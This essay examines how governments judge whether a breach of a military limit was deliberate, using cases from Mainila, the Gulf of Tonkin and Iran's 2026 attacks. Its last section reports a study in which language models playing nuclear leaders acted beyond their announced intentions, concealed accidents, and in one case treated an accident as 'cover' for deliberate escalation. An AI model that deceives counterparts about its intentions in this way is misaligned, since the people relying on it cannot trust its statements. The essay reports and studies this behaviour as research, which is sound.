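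A Soviet planner would have done better to ask what the American denial was based on than to study it for signs of lying. The planner would have found no such signs, and might have concluded either that the ship's crew was mistaken or that American officials lied very well. A government that denies an attack within hours can have done little more than ask the unit concerned, whose members have the strongest reason to hide it. A denial deserves more weight once investigators from outside the unit have counted its ammunition, examined its film and questioned its crews separately.

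### Firing across the line of control

Happymon Jacob, an Indian scholar of international relations, describes more routine local decisions to open fire in Kashmir. India and Pakistan agreed in 2003 to stop firing across the line of control, the military boundary that divides the territory, and have since accused each other of thousands of violations. Drawing on interviews with officers from both armies, Jacob argues in *Line on Fire* (2019) that most of these incidents are not planned by either side's government or high command. Troops open fire because the other side has started to build a bunker near the line, because a comrade has died, or to test a newly arrived unit. A commander's temper can also matter. The firing can still draw in both governments.

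The strongest evidence against a purely local explanation for the firing between India and Pakistan came in February 2021. India had counted more than 5,000 ceasefire violations in 2020, but the firing stopped almost completely after the two armies' directors of military operations promised to observe the ceasefire strictly. If the generals' announcement could stop the firing, their governments could have stopped it earlier.

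That does not mean they had ordered it. Jacob's explanation and the silence of 2021 are compatible if commanders on both sides had allowed local units to fire when they liked. Even so, firing along a hundred kilometres of front on the same night would point to an order.

### Iran's "isolated" units, March 2026

On 28 February 2026 American and Israeli strikes killed Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, and several of his senior commanders. Iran fired missiles and drones at Arab states around the Gulf. The next day its drones hit the port of Duqm in Oman, which had been mediating between Iran and the United States. The Jerusalem Post (2026) reported that one drone struck a residence for foreign workers and injured one person, and that debris from another fell near fuel tanks.

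Iran's foreign minister, Abbas Araghchi, told Al Jazeera that the attack on Oman was "not our choice". He said military units were "independent and somehow isolated" and were acting on general instructions received in advance. Arab Times' *Iran’s military units are acting independently* (2026) pointed out that this explanation could also serve as an excuse and a way to calm Iran's neighbours. On 7 March President Masoud Pezeshkian apologised to the neighbouring countries that Iran had attacked and said the armed forces had acted on their own initiative after losing their commanders.

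Middle East Forum's *Tehran Apologizes for Gulf Arab Strikes as Missile Capability Crumbles* (2026), an opinion article by the journalist Mardo Soghom, argues that Iran's attacks on Gulf Arab states were too large and too well coordinated to be the work of confused units, which would have fired sporadically. Iran reportedly fired 137 missiles and 209 drones at the United Arab Emirates on the first day alone, and it attacked Bahrain, Qatar and Kuwait within hours. Tehran had also threatened before the war to spread any conflict across the region.

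These figures are good evidence against Pezeshkian's claim, but much weaker evidence against Araghchi's. According to Mishra, in *‘Not our choice’*, Araghchi defended the wider attacks and told Gulf governments to put pressure on Iran's enemies instead. He disowned only the attack on Oman, where a couple of drones had hit a country that Iran had strong reasons to spare. A unit with general instructions to attack ports used by the Americans might have chosen Duqm without asking anyone.

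Coordination also does not prove that anyone was in command on the day. The Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, which controls Iran's ballistic missiles, split itself into 31 provincial commands in 2008 so that each could fight on if the leadership died, according to *Chaos in Iran’s chain-of-command, questions swirl over who really controls Tehran* (Hilotin, 2026). Units with prepared plans could have fired together at the Emirates without hearing from Tehran. The leaders would still have ordered those attacks, because they had chosen the targets beforehand, but some of them were dead by then and could no longer call the attacks off.

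A planner could look for differences between the commands. If Tehran controlled the firing, the attacks should start, stop and change targets at about the same time everywhere. If the commands were isolated, some should keep firing at countries that others had begun to spare. Launch points would be the best evidence, and the American and Israeli forces hunting the launchers probably had a good record of them.

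A planner could also look at what happened after an order to stop. Pezeshkian said an interim leadership council had decided on 6 March to halt attacks on neighbours unless attacks on Iran came from their territory. Soghom argues that the Guards had lost still more commanders by then, so if Tehran could control them in March, it could have controlled them in February. But a government may need a week to restore contact with its units. Air strikes had also cut Iran's launches from hundreds in the first two days to a few dozen a day, so a further fall after 7 March may not have been caused by the order.

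The excuse also becomes less convincing with time. On 11 July Araghchi visited Oman to discuss the security of the Strait of Hormuz, and within a day there were reports of Iranian attacks on targets in Oman, according to Hilotin. By then Iran's leaders had had four months to reconnect with their units or change the general instructions. If they had done neither, they had accepted the risk of more attacks like the one on Duqm.

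### Three ships in the Strait of Hormuz, July 2026

A better-documented case began that same week. The United States and Iran had signed a truce on 17 June. Overnight on 6–7 July, Iranian forces hit three commercial ships in the strait, including a Qatari gas tanker, according to The Times of Israel's *Iran hardliners launched Hormuz attacks in defiance of leaders, undermining US deal*.

Within hours, Iranian officials told Washington that rogue operators were responsible, but by the next morning the United States had bombed Iran. According to Hindustan Times' *Inside Trump's Oval Office Decision to Ditch the Iran Ceasefire*, President Trump asked his aides whether they thought Iran was serious about a final deal, and after talking to them decided it was not. He was asking Kydd and Walter's question, and he concluded that Iran's leaders were unwilling.

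Iranian officials gave Fassihi a different account for *How Iranian hard-liners prevailed and sabotaged peace deal with US*, a September New York Times report. Pezeshkian had telephoned General Ahmad Vahidi, the head of the Guards, and demanded an explanation. Vahidi said he had neither authorised the attack nor known about it. Field commanders had relied on a standing order that let them attack any ship that defied Iran's control of the strait, without waiting for approval. Iranian inquiries traced the decision to Hossein Taeb, a cleric and former intelligence chief who opposed the truce. The Guards' headquarters never claimed the attack, although it routinely claimed others.

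This account has several weaknesses. Fassihi's sources were anonymous, and officials who wanted to return to negotiations had a motive to blame their rivals. An Iranian diplomat publicly justified the firing on 8 July by saying the United States had set up a shipping lane without Tehran's agreement. According to Mint's *Iran’s secret plan to escalate the war*, hard-line leaders had distrusted the truce from the start and used the following two months to prepare for a bigger fight. That suggests they did not regret its end, though they may have been preparing because they expected to be attacked.

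AGSI's *Who Authorized Iranian Strikes Against U.S. Vessels?* reported that in October a spokesman for the Guards denied any rogue action and said that nobody could ignore the chain of command. His denial is fairly weak evidence of an order, because a military spokesman would be unlikely to admit that a cleric had started a war without his commander's knowledge. By October the Guards were also fighting that war and had no reason to disown its first shots.

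Taeb's later career is more informative. The new supreme leader, Mojtaba Khamenei, recently put him in charge of the Basij, the militia that suppresses dissent. By contrast, the American air force removed the commander of the pilots' group after Sukhaya Rechka. A leader who promotes the man his investigators blame either approved of the attack or did not mind it. But nobody has seen Khamenei in public since he took office, and President Pezeshkian asked for proof when generals told him that Khamenei had approved the attack. If Iran's president could not find out who had authorised it, American intelligence would have struggled to do so overnight.

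On the evidence published so far, a powerful faction most likely breached the limits without authorisation, though an order from the supreme leader's office is a serious alternative. The word "rogue" can be unhelpful here because the commanders who fired may have believed they were following orders, and may have been right under the standing order. The president and the head of the Guards may also have been truthful when they said they had authorised nothing.

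### Should intent matter?

Vice President JD Vance offered a rule that makes all these inquiries unnecessary. "If they shoot at ships, we're going to knock the hell out of them," he said, according to Hindustan Times. Lawyers call this kind of rule strict liability, under which whoever is responsible for the forces is liable for what they do, regardless of intent. International law makes a state responsible even for what its soldiers do beyond their orders, although that alone does not entitle the victim to retaliate.

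The best argument for strict liability is that it rewards leaders for controlling their forces. In Morrow's model of discipline, a government polices its soldiers only if the burden of doing so, D, is below 1, the value it places on one soldier's compliance. If the enemy makes it lose an extra L for every soldier who violates the limit, the government will police its soldiers whenever D is below 1 + L. A government with a D of 1.5 ignores violations if the enemy forgives them, but stops them if L is more than 0.5.

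Forgiving unauthorised breaches also encourages leaders to arrange for some. A government that escapes punishment whenever it can blame a local commander has a reason to give its commanders vague instructions and avoid learning what they do. The legal scholar Daryl Levinson argued in *Collective Sanctions* (2003) that punishing a group can make sense even when most of its members are innocent, because the group can often identify and restrain the guilty more easily than an outsider can.

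The same formula shows where the argument fails. A government with a D of 10, because it has lost contact with its units or a rival faction commands them, will not police them unless L is more than 9. A smaller penalty hurts the government without changing what it does. The penalty can also raise D. In 2001 and 2002, Israel demanded that Arafat's Palestinian Authority arrest militants while Israeli forces bombed the Authority's police and security buildings, which made arrests harder.

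Strict liability also helps spoilers, because if any attack on a ship ends the truce, any faction that can get hold of a missile launcher can end it. James Fearon and David Laitin described an alternative in a 1996 article on peace between ethnic groups. Each group overlooks offences by individual members of the other and trusts that group to punish them. This can keep the peace with little effort, but only if each side believes that the punishments really happen, and a government that promotes the offender will not be trusted again.

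A victim can combine the two approaches by telling the other government in advance what it must do after an unauthorised breach, and retaliating only if it doesn't. The victim could demand that the government dismiss the commander, pay for the damage and withdraw the order he relied on. Leaders too weak to dismiss a man like Taeb would still fail this test, but some of the demands require very little power. Iran's leaders signed a truce that promised free passage through the strait, yet on Fassihi's account they let field commanders fire on ships without asking anyone. They may not have been able to stop Taeb, but they could at least have told the commanders that the order no longer applied.

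## How do staged incidents and false reports mislead a government?

Iranian forces really did hit three ships in July 2026, and the dispute was about who had authorised them. In other cases the enemy has not attacked at all, or has prepared an innocent explanation in advance. A government can reach a false attribution in four ways:

- Somebody stages an incident and blames the enemy for it.
- The enemy breaks a limit deliberately and passes the breach off as an accident.
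- A third party attacks one side in the hope that it will retaliate against the other.
- Somebody reports an attack that did not happen.

Sometimes the accusing government is the one deceiving both its own citizens and any foreign government that has to decide whom to believe.

### Mainila, 26 November 1939

In the autumn of 1939 the Soviet Union asked Finland for territory near Leningrad and a naval base, and offered other land in exchange. Finland refused. The two countries had a non-aggression pact, so the Soviet Union needed a reason to abandon it. On 26 November it announced that Finnish artillery had fired seven shells at Mainila, a Soviet border village, killing four people and wounding nine. Vyacheslav Molotov, the foreign minister, demanded that Finland pull its troops back from the border.

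Finland replied the next day that its border guards had noticed the explosions, but that all its artillery was too far back to have caused them. According to Wikipedia's *Shelling of Mainila*, three Finnish observation posts had detected the shells landing about 800 metres inside Soviet territory. Finland suggested that Soviet troops might have had a training accident. It offered to withdraw its forces if the Soviet Union withdrew its own by the same distance. It also proposed that border officers from both countries investigate together under a 1928 convention, according to a U.S. telegram that the State Department later published.

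Molotov answered that the denial mocked the victims. The Soviet Union renounced the pact, broke off relations on 29 November and invaded the next day.

Archives have since confirmed that the Soviet side arranged the shelling. The evidence includes the papers of Andrei Zhdanov, the Communist Party leader in Leningrad. The Russian historian Pavel Aptekar found that the daily reports of Soviet troops in the area recorded no casualties. Soviet war games in March 1938 and March 1939 had started from border incidents at Mainila. A retired general told an interviewer in 1985 that his group had fired a secret new projectile there under precise orders, but he died the next year and nobody could check his story.

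The Finnish government knew where its guns were, so the shelling did not deceive it, but it misjudged the purpose of the Soviet accusations. Väinö Tanner, who became foreign minister soon afterwards, admitted in his memoirs that Finnish politicians had thought the hostile Soviet press was meant to pressure them into a deal, when it was preparing Soviet readers for war. On the morning after the shelling, Soviet newspapers were already full of reports of angry workers' meetings across the country. This suggests that somebody had planned the coverage in advance, although a government that controlled every newspaper and factory could have arranged a lot overnight.

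### Breaches that pass for accidents

An enemy can disguise a deliberate breach as an accident by making it resemble accidents that already happen. He can attack once, in poor visibility, near a permitted target, and then apologise. He only has to create enough doubt for a cautious government to hold back.

In December 1937, during Japan's invasion of China, Japanese naval aircraft sank the American gunboat *Panay* on the Yangtze. Japan said its pilots had mistaken the ship for a Chinese one, apologised and paid about 2.2 million dollars. But the *Panay* displayed large American flags, and historians still disagree about whether the pilots or their superiors knew what they were attacking. The United States accepted the apology, which was reasonable for a government that did not want a war with Japan, whatever it believed about the pilots.

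A series of supposed accidents is easier to judge than a single one. Lost crews and faulty missiles should hit worthless places as well as useful ones. If one protected site in ten were worth destroying to the enemy, and errors hit protected sites at random, the chance that three in a row would all hit valuable ones is one in a thousand. Such a run is less suspicious in practice, because fighting is often heaviest around valuable sites and the victim may never hear about missiles that landed in empty fields. Planners should therefore count every stray weapon they can find before concluding that the strikes were deliberate.

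### An attack by a third party

Israel and the Palestine Liberation Organization (PLO) had kept an uneasy ceasefire across the Lebanese border since July 1981. On 3 June 1982 gunmen shot and badly wounded Shlomo Argov, the Israeli ambassador in London. They belonged to the Abu Nidal Organization, which had split from the PLO and murdered several of its officials.

Israeli intelligence officers suspected Abu Nidal at once, but Prime Minister Menachem Begin and his colleagues thought the distinction between him and the PLO unimportant. Israel bombed PLO targets in Lebanon the next day, the PLO shelled northern Israel, and on 6 June Israel invaded. Abu Nidal was a spoiler whom the PLO could not control, so his attack was hardly evidence of what its leaders wanted. The officers were right, but it made no difference, probably because Ariel Sharon, the defence minister, had been planning an invasion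 for months.

### The air raids of August 1914

Germany declared war on France because of air raids that never took place. In *Germany's Declaration of War with France, 3 August 1914* (1914), the German ambassador accused one French airman of trying to destroy buildings near Wesel and another of bombing the railway near Karlsruhe and Nuremberg. Haniel (1914), a German diplomat in the United States, told the American government the same day that France had attacked German territory several times since 1 August.

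France denied the charges. During the war, the mayor of Nuremberg wrote that the army corps command there had never received any report of bombs on the nearby railways. A telephone call to that command on 3 August would have produced the same answer. After the war, an Allied commission called the charges "entirely false".

It is less clear whether the German government lied or believed a bad report. In Airminded's *First strike?*, the historian Brett Holman thinks it invented the raids. He allows that nervous civilians might have reported aircraft that were not there, as people had reported imaginary airships before the war, but admits that imagined explosions are harder to explain. An air raid is easy to invent because aircraft come and go without leaving much trace. Holman's *The phantom phantom air raid*, also on Airminded, describes a clearer lie, a leaflet raid on Berlin that the Nazi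 government made up in 1933. He concludes that nobody ever seems to have thought those aircraft existed.

The reports of 1914 did not cause the war with France, because Germany's war plan already required it to defeat France before turning on Russia. A government in that position has little reason to call Nuremberg to check a report. France's complaints were easier to verify, because its protest of 2 August about German troops crossing the border named the villages and the units.

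### The Gulf of Tonkin, 4 August 1964

A false report from the Gulf of Tonkin in 1964 misled people who had the power to start a war and who mostly believed what they heard. American destroyers were collecting radio and radar signals off North Vietnam while South Vietnamese commandos raided the same coast under an American programme. On 2 August, three North Vietnamese torpedo boats attacked the destroyer *Maddox*. The U.S. Naval Institute's *Truth About Tonkin* (2008) treats that attack as beyond doubt.

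President Lyndon Johnson did not retaliate. His defence secretary, Robert McNamara, thought a local commander might have acted on impulse, and intercepted messages showed that the boats had received conflicting orders. But Johnson warned North Vietnam of "grave consequences" if it attacked again, an approach similar to tit-for-two-tats, which forgives one breach and punishes a second.

At 6.15 pm on 4 August, local time, a US Marine listening post at Phu Bai, in South Vietnam, warned that North Vietnam might be planning an operation against the *Maddox* and a second destroyer, the *Turner Joy*. Captain John Herrick, who commanded the patrol, headed out to sea. The night was dark and cloudy, and contacts kept appearing and vanishing on the ships' radar. At 9.34 one seemed to approach at nearly 40 knots and then turn away, as a boat would after launching a torpedo. Both ships opened fire. Over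 the next two hours the *Turner Joy* fired more than 300 rounds, and the crews thought they had dodged over two dozen torpedoes. Navy pilots overhead dropped flares and saw no boats.

Within an hour after the shooting ended, Herrick reported that the action left "many doubts", though he still believed an ambush had been attempted at the start. He recommended a search for wreckage after sunrise and added that the *Maddox* had never positively identified a boat.

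News of Herrick's doubts first reached Washington at about 12.30 pm local time. By 2 pm, less than three hours after the destroyers stopped firing, Johnson had approved air strikes. But the doubts were spreading, and he wanted confirmation of the attack. At 2.33 pm the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications, issued a translation of what looked like a North Vietnamese report on the battle. According to the translation, the North Vietnamese had shot down two planes and "sacrificed two ships". McNamara and the military chiefs met shortly before 5 pm and concluded that the attack had taken place. American aircraft bombed North Vietnam's naval bases the next day. Congress soon gave Johnson authority to use force in Southeast Asia, with only two senators voting against.

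Robert Hanyok, an NSA historian, later reviewed the intercepts and concluded in *Skunks, Bogies, Silent Hounds, and the Flying Fish* that there had been no attack and that the North Vietnamese navy had spent the night salvaging two boats damaged on 2 August. The NSA published his study internally in 2001. According to the National Security Archive, a research group that seeks the release of government records, senior NSA officials resisted releasing it publicly until *The New York Times* reported the dispute in 2005.

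Hanyok's evidence shows where a check would have caught each error:

1. *The warning.* The message behind it told boats to make ready for "military operations" but included no target, and the Vietnamese phrase can also refer to a voyage. A US Navy station in the Philippines read the same message as an order about refuelling. It gave its version a low priority, so the report came out two hours after the shooting ended. Comparing the two translations would have shown that the attack was only one station's interpretation.
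2. *The correction.* Just as the destroyers opened fire, Phu Bai reported that a tug was to tow both damaged torpedo boats, including one it had named in the warning. The NSA should have told everyone who had received the warning. It suggested instead that other boats might have come from a base at Quang Khe. The boats there carried no torpedoes, and a chart and a ruler would have shown that they needed to travel at nearly 70 miles an hour, 58 per cent above their top speed.
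3. *The torpedoes.* The sonar picked up torpedo noises whenever a destroyer turned, because the rudder reflected the sound of the ship's own propellers. Anyone could have compared the times of the noises with the times of the turns, and Herrick's officers eventually worked this out themselves.
4. *The radar contacts.* The first supposed torpedo came from about 6,200 yards, although North Vietnamese crews were supposed to launch from under 1,000. The *Maddox* had detected North Vietnamese radar earlier that day but detected none during the fight. The attackers would have had to find two fast ships far out at sea, in the dark, without using radar.
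5. *The battle report.* The North Vietnamese had filed the message for transmission at 10.42 pm, almost an hour before the shooting stopped, so it could not describe the outcome. The Philippine station had translated "two comrades", not two ships. The NSA had also joined two separate messages into one, and the first probably referred to the losses of 2 August. The filing time alone should have stopped anyone from using it as proof.
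6. *The decision.* McNamara and the chiefs relied on five pieces of evidence. Two came from that single mistaken translation, two were disputed sightings of lights, and the last was an admiral's opinion that the attack had occurred. They could have waited for the search that Herrick recommended.

Johnson could have waited a day to strike the North Vietnamese bases, since they would still have been there and no American had been hurt. But he was running for re-election against Barry Goldwater, who wanted a harder line on Vietnam, and delay could have made him look weak.

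Six weeks later the Americans did wait for evidence. On 18 September two other destroyers in the gulf fired almost 300 rounds at radar contacts and claimed to have sunk as many as five vessels. The military chiefs prepared another strike but first ordered a search, which found neither debris nor oil. Johnson did not retaliate. He may have been more cautious because of what had happened in August, or less eager because he already had his resolution from Congress.

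### Did the intelligence agency mislead the president?

Hanyok accuses some NSA staff of deliberately choosing evidence to fit the story that an attack took place on 4 August. The agency's official chronology used six of the 59 intelligence reports relevant to that day, and all six seemed to support an attack. One summary contained the sentence "Khoai had met the enemy", apparently about a North Vietnamese squadron commander, but the original message gave instructions for what a boat should do when it met the enemy. Nobody used a North Vietnamese summary of 6 August that described fighting on 2 and 5 August but not on the 4th. Hanyok found no sign that officials had ordered the staff to select evidence this way. He thinks the staff believed the attack had happened and explained away whatever contradicted it.

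In NSA's *The Gulf of Tonkin Mystery* (2005), Louis Giles, the agency's director of policy, agreed that there had been no attack but rejected the accusation. He pointed out that the chronology was an internal document and that the agency had sent its other reports to many officials as it issued them. Even Johnson knew about the uncertainty over "comrades". Giles also cited McNamara's 1968 testimony that the intercepts were "not the deciding factor", and concluded that the government had relied mainly on eyewitnesses aboard the destroyers.

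Giles is right about the chronology, which went to ten recipients in October and so can't have influenced a decision made in August, though Congress later relied on it. But the agency's first summary, early on 5 August, treated the mistaken translation as confirmation that two boats had sunk. The eyewitnesses were not independent of the intercepts either, because Phu Bai had warned the crews to expect an attack. Johnson approved the strikes before the second message arrived, so it did not prompt his decision, but it did help to overcome the doubts that might have changed his mind.

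Giles also argued, correctly, that the lack of intercepted attack orders could not prove there was no attack, but it can still be strong evidence against one. Suppose an official was 90 per cent sure of an attack, and American listeners had a one in ten chance of missing all the radio traffic from a real one. Hearing no traffic should have cut his confidence to about 47 per cent. These numbers are invented, but the Americans had intercepted orders, tracking reports and talk between boats on 2 August, which suggests they were unlikely to miss everything in a real attack.

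### What a deceiver can copy and what costs more to fake

Deceivers imitate the evidence that investigators usually trust. At Gleiwitz in 1939, SS men broadcast a message in Polish and left the body of Franciszek Honiok, a German citizen known for his Polish sympathies, whom the police had arrested the day before. A body is persuasive because people assume that nobody would kill someone to support a false story.

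Evidence that a deceiver can fake can be almost useless for telling a real attack from a staged one. Suppose a real attack leaves fragments of enemy shells 95 per cent of the time, and a deceiver manages to plant such fragments 90 per cent of the time. Finding them is then only 1.06 times as likely after a real attack as after a staged one. If a neutral country's radar would detect 80 per cent of real attacks but a deceiver could fool it only 5 per cent of the time, a detection would be 16 times as likely after a real attack.

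The best evidence is therefore what the deceiver does not control or would need many people to forge. He can't extend the range of a gun, and he would struggle to alter a neutral country's radar record or the routine paperwork of soldiers who don't know that an incident is about to happen. The Soviet casualty reports at Mainila and the North Vietnamese radio traffic about tugs and fuel were evidence of this kind. Routine traffic can also be faked, as it was before the Normandy landings in 1944, when Allied radio operators imitated an entire army group in south-east England, but that took months and a large staff.

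When a government may be passing off a deliberate breach as an accident, the signs that are hard to fake come after the incident. For example, the government can hand over the original orders and the crew's recordings before anyone has had time to edit them.

### When a government refuses an inquiry

An inquiry is riskier for a government that staged an incident than for one that suffered a real attack, so refusing an inquiry should raise suspicion. But a genuine victim may also refuse, because foreign officers would see its border defences or because it expects them to be biased. If, for example, deceivers refuse 90 per cent of the time and genuine victims 45 per cent, a planner who put the chance that an incident was staged at one in three should raise it to one in two after a refusal.

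The Soviet Union's refusal of a joint inquiry into the shelling at Mainila correctly suggested that its accusation against Finland was false. The same inference would have been wrong about Antung in 1950, when the Soviet Union vetoed a UN commission to investigate an attack that the United States had already partly admitted.

An offer to cooperate can also mislead. In the Antung case, the United States made such an offer before it admitted that its own pilot might be to blame. Some governments may offer an inquiry because they are sure the other side will refuse.

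### When the wrong side claims the attack

A false claim of responsibility can be convincing because it exposes the group making it to retaliation. An armed group may still make one to gain credit, protect an ally or wreck a truce. Hezbollah, perhaps wanting the credit, claimed responsibility for the shells at Misgav Am that Israel's own artillery had fired.

In September 2019 drones and missiles hit the Saudi oil plant at Abqaiq. The Houthis, an Iranian-backed armed movement in Yemen, said they had launched them. UN experts concluded that the weapons lacked the range to have come from Houthi territory and had approached from the north, while Yemen lies to the south. The United States blamed Iran, which denied it. If Saudi Arabia had accepted the Houthis' claim, it would have retaliated against the wrong enemy.

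A planner can test a group's claim of responsibility for an attack by asking for details that only the attacker would know, such as the launch site or the number of weapons, before they become public. A group that worked with the real attacker could still pass this test, so the planner should also check whether the group's weapons could have reached the target.

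## How well do people and AI systems judge whether a breach was meant?

Two officials can read the same report of a stray shell and disagree about whether the enemy aimed it, because they have different ideas of how governments behave. In *Hypotheses on Misperception* (1968), the political scientist Robert Jervis argued that officials tend to see other governments as more centralised, disciplined and coordinated than they are. An official knows how much bargaining and muddle goes into his own government's decisions but sees only the results of the enemy's, so he looks for a single plan behind them. If a result harms his country, he is inclined to think the harm was intended.

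In the late 1880s, Germany and the United States were trying to settle a dispute over Samoa while their agents on the islands acted provocatively. Each government tended to assume that its own agents were obeying instructions and that the other side's agents were carrying out official policy. In such a case, Jervis wrote, each government believes the other is mistaking a friendly policy for a hostile one.

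Governments also overestimate how clear their own intentions are. Jervis, drawing on George Quester's study of bombing, noted that early in the Second World War Britain and Germany each knew which limits it was trying to keep and why it made apparent exceptions, such as the German attack on Rotterdam. Each wrongly assumed that the enemy could see this too. A government whose missile has gone astray could make the same mistake and see no need to explain the accident.

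### Why analysts overlook accidents

Richards Heuer's *Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (1999) collects articles he wrote for CIA analysts between 1978 and 1986. In one chapter, *Biases in Perception of Cause and Effect* (Center for the Study of Intelligence, 1999), Heuer wrote that analysts overestimate how far other countries are following a plan, even though they know accidents happen. He compared the analyst to a storyteller who has to build a coherent account from fragments. A deliberate plan makes a more coherent account than a blunder or a badly executed order, and evidence of such mistakes seldom arrives in time because it tends to come from memoirs and from files that governments open years later.

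Random events can also look planned. During the Second World War, the clusters of German bomb hits in London were close to random, but Londoners had theories about where the bombs fell and sometimes chose where to live accordingly. R. D. Clarke, an actuary, divided part of south London into 576 equal squares and counted 537 hits by flying bombs. If the bombs had fallen at random, about nine squares should have had four or more hits, and eight did. Before treating a cluster of hits as evidence of aim, a planner should work out how many clusters chance would produce along the whole front.

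Experience doesn't reliably correct the habit. Jervis described an experiment in which advanced police students saw more violence in a set of pictures than beginners did. Their training had made them more likely to see violence, but the experiment couldn't show whether it had made them more accurate. Specialists who know the enemy's circumstances should have an advantage, but Heuer noticed that they can take on the outlook of the country they study. When Soviet and Chinese troops clashed on their border in 1969, the CIA's specialists on the Soviet Union thought China was being provocative, while its specialists on China blamed the Soviets. A government that consulted only one group would have received a confident and probably one-sided answer.

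### Character and circumstances

The "fundamental attribution error" is the habit of explaining other people's actions by their character and giving too little weight to their circumstances. In a 1967 experiment by Edward Jones and Victor Harris, students read essays for or against Fidel Castro and estimated what each writer really thought of him. Some students knew that the writer had not chosen which side to argue. They still rated the writer of a favourable essay at about 44 and the writer of a hostile one at about 23, on a scale from 10 to 70 where higher scores meant more support for Castro.

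When a crew misreads an order and fires a shell, we learn little about the enemy's leaders, just as we learn little about a writer from an essay they were required to write. Character may also be a weaker guide to future behaviour than people expect. *Intuitive Theories of Behavior* (Arkes and Kajdasz, 2011) cites the psychologist Walter Mischel's finding that people's behaviour is surprisingly inconsistent from one situation to the next.

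Jonathan Mercer applied this research to international politics in *Reputation and International Politics* (1996). He argued that governments attribute the other side's behavior to its character when they dislike it, and to its circumstances when they like it. By this logic, an enemy who crosses a mutual limit looks aggressive, but one who keeps to it for a year seems to have had no choice, and so earns little trust. Heuer's chapter gives an example from the peace talks between Egypt and Israel in 1978 and 1979. Israelis attributed their own willingness to compromise to a love of peace, and Egypt's to its failing economy and Israel's military strength. Egyptians also credited themselves with a love of peace, and thought American pressure explained Israel's concessions.

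Mercer studied whether governments gain reputations for resolve, using cases from the crises before the First World War. His theory extends easily to accidents, but those cases don't test that extension.

People may also call harm intentional when the person responsible only foresaw it. The philosopher Joshua Knobe asked people in a Manhattan park about a lieutenant who orders a squad to a hilltop, knowing that this will put the men in the line of fire and not caring. About three-quarters said he put them there intentionally. In another version, the order took the men out of the line of fire, and the lieutenant cared just as little. Only about three in ten said he took them out of it intentionally. If victims of collateral damage reason this way, they may call the deaths from a raid deliberate while the government that ordered it sincerely denies having meant to kill anyone.

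### When suspicion is reasonable

Leaders who tend to suspect the enemy can still be right about a particular breach. Jervis thought that leaders imagine a hostile plan more often than they overlook a real one, but he gave examples and did not count cases. Counting would be difficult, and Levy (1983), in *Misperception and the Causes of War*, discussed the problems of identifying misperceptions and assessing whether they cause wars. To show that a government misread a breach, a historian has to know what the enemy intended. To show that the mistake mattered, the historian also has to know that the government would otherwise have acted differently. Germany, for instance, would have gone to war with France in 1914 even without the reports of air raids.

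The enemy gains from being believed, so one who broke the limit on purpose may deny it as readily as one whose missile went astray. In that case, a planner is right to give the denial no weight, though the enemy may think him prejudiced.

Jervis added that leaders would not necessarily benefit from correcting their suspicion. They may think that trusting a hostile state would do so much harm that they prefer to risk an unnecessary quarrel with a friendly one. This is a good argument for preparing for an unlikely attack, but it does not make the attack more likely. A planner who confuses the need to prepare with the likelihood of attack may later cite his own precautions as a sign of how dangerous the enemy is.

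The players in the experiments by Fudenberg and his colleagues knew the error rate, and they were much less suspicious than the officials Jervis described. So officials might benefit more from a good estimate of how often an enemy's missiles stray than from advice to be less suspicious, though the players also had far less at stake, which may explain some of the difference.

### Accidents in a simulated nuclear crisis

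In *AI Arms and Influence*, Kenneth Payne (2026) had three large language models, the kind of AI system behind chatbots, play the leaders of two fictional nuclear powers in simulated crises. The models were OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash. Each pair of models played six games and each model played itself once, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns. The scenarios included a test of an alliance, a race for mineral rights and a fear that the enemy was about to strike first.

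On every turn, both models assessed their opponent and forecast its next move. Each then announced an intention and privately chose one of 30 actions, which did not have to match the stated intention. The actions ranged from complete surrender to a nuclear attack on the enemy's capital and cities. Neither model saw the other's choice until both had decided.

Payne built accidents into the game. When a model chose an action at least as extreme as announcing that it was considering nuclear weapons, the program might replace that action with one that was one to three steps more extreme. The chance of this was 5, 10 or 15 per cent, depending on whether the assessed risk of miscalculation was low, medium or high. The program told the model about the accident, but the opponent saw only the more extreme action.

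There were 46 accidents, spread across 18 of the 21 games. The side that the scenario cast as the aggressor had 34 of them, which Payne attributes to its more frequent nuclear moves. The program prompted the models to consider telling their opponents about an accident, but none ever described a move as unintended.

Some of this silence was calculated. After one accident, Claude wrote in its private reasoning that the accident might "actually provide cover for this deliberate nuclear posturing". GPT-5.2 described one of its own accidents as opening a "madman" window, in which the opponent might believe GPT-5.2 was willing to escalate unpredictably. An AI adviser's silence after an apparent breach would therefore be poor evidence that the breach was deliberate.

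According to Payne, the opponents read accidents as aggression. After one of Claude's accidents, GPT-5.2 wrote that its opponent showed "a consistent escalation bias". Payne calls this a textbook case of the fundamental attribution error and cites Mercer. He supports the finding with quotations but doesn't report how often a model considered that a move might be an accident.

The most destructive accident came near the end of a game in which GPT-5.2 believed that its government's survival was at stake. It announced a campaign of several battlefield nuclear strikes and chose that option, limiting the strikes to military targets in its reasoning. The program turned them into an attack on the enemy's capital and cities, and the game ended on that turn. Someone who compared the announcement with the attack would have concluded that GPT-5.2 had lied. Even Payne writes in some footnotes that it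 chose all-out nuclear war, although he explains in the main text that it did not.

### Were the models wrong to suspect each other?

Suspicion was more justified among Payne's models than the attribution error suggests. On his figures, their actions went well beyond their announced intentions roughly 105 times. Even if all 46 accidents were among these, more than half were deliberate. A model that called every such move deliberate would have been right more often than not, without looking at any evidence. A model shows judgement only if it calls deliberate moves deliberate more often than it calls accidents deliberate.

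Gemini misread one of Claude's accidents but was still right about its opponent. It complained that Claude had gone beyond its stated intent in four of the last five turns. Even at the game's highest accident rate, an independent 15 per cent chance per move, four or more accidents in five turns would happen about once in 450 times, so at least some of those moves were almost certainly deliberate. Over the whole tournament, 60 to 70 per cent of Claude's actions at the higher levels of escalation were more aggressive than it had announced.

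The program also encouraged the models to think in terms of character. A panel headed "significant past deceptions" showed each model earlier occasions when its opponent had gone far beyond its announced intention. Because the opponent's accidents looked like ordinary moves, some were presumably listed there as deceptions. One side's briefing also described the rival leader as erratic, with a "dangerously high" tolerance for risk. A human analyst given the same briefing and panel might well have reached the same conclusions.

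Payne does not say whether the models were told that an opponent could have accidents. A model that had just had an accident itself could have inferred this, but a fair test would tell every player how often moves went wrong, as Fudenberg and colleagues did in their experiment.

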